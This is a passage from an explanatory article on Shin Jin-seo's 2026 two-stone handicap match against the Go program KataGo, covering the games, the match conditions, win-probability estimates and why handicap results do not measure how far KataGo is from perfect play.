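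Attacks that exploit KataGo's weaknesses matter for measuring how far it is from perfect play, because a perfect player would have no such weaknesses. Morse finds these attacks uninteresting, because developers can train KataGo against any weakness that someone finds and because looking for weaknesses has little to do with playing good Go. This is reasonable as a view of the game.

### Shin Jin-seo's match with two handicap stones

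When Shin played KataGo in Seoul in July 2026, he took Black and placed two stones before KataGo's first move. He did not use a cyclic attack. White received only half a point of komi, so Black's head start was worth about 18.5 points. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin began the final game with an estimated 99% chance of winning. That estimate does not account for how much stronger KataGo is.

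The time limits favoured Shin. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. The organizers also left KataGo's handicap mode off, according to Morse. That mode makes KataGo play as if it could search more than its opponent, so it chooses complicated moves that a weaker player is likely to answer badly. Without it, KataGo plays more as it would against an equal.

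Shin lost the first game on 17 July. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports that he resigned after 245 moves. KataGo's first move was so unusual that Shin thought the program was trying to trick him. He played too cautiously, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre.

Two days later Shin won by 4.5 points. In *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 천 (2026) calls this the first win by a professional against KataGo in an official game. Shin chose a long, complicated corner sequence that he had memorized, which filled part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He still had to survive a difficult fight in the middle of the game, and said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing.

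In the third game, on 21 July, Shin avoided large fights and concentrated on securing territory. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves (강 2026, *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*). He had points to spare, so he was willing to give up a few to simplify the position.

### The gap between people and programs

The match shows that the best human player can beat KataGo with two handicap stones, under favourable conditions. Many people had doubted this. Professionals often play FineArt, a strong Chinese program, online with the same handicap and about a minute per move. Morse estimates that FineArt wins around 90% of these games, and slightly fewer against the very best players. If Shin's chance of winning each game had been 10%, he would have had only about a 3% chance of winning at least two out of three.

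So he probably had a better chance than that, perhaps because he had more time to think and KataGo was not in handicap mode. But three games are too few to tell how much better. At the usual 95% confidence level, two wins in three are consistent with a chance of winning anywhere from 9% to 99%.

The match also doesn't show how Shin would do in an even game. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie played AlphaGo without a handicap in 2016 and 2017 and won one game out of eight between them. Shin finished the third game 7 points below his head start, which is close to a normal komi, but Morse doesn't believe this means he could have played KataGo almost evenly. In an even game, Shin would have had no spare points to give up for simplicity, and he would have had to take on more of the fights that he avoided.

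### Why a handicap does not measure the distance to perfect play

Those 7 points are the difference between how many points Shin and KataGo each lost compared with perfect play. Shin may have lost 10 points and KataGo 3, or Shin 40 and KataGo 33, and the final score would be the same.

Handicap games also reward moves that are likely to confuse the opponent, even if those moves would lose more points against a perfect reply. If two stones are enough for Black to force a win, as everyone assumes, White's position is lost from the start, and such moves are White's best practical chance. In that case, KataGo could have lost the second and third games without making a mistake, and it could have won the first only because Shin made one.

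Morse guesses that KataGo is within one full stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, and would be surprised if a perfect player gained even as much as komi against it. He thinks so because KataGo can barely gain anything when it plays against itself or other top programs, and most of the mistakes he sees in these games lose a fraction of a point. This is an expert's impression, and there is no exact answer to compare it with. As with the 7×7 book, the programs may also share errors that don't show up in their games against each other.

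Morse's guess also assumes that the perfect player does not know which positions KataGo misjudges. The margin can be far larger against an opponent who does. Shin needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo, while Pelrine, a much weaker player, beat a KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start.
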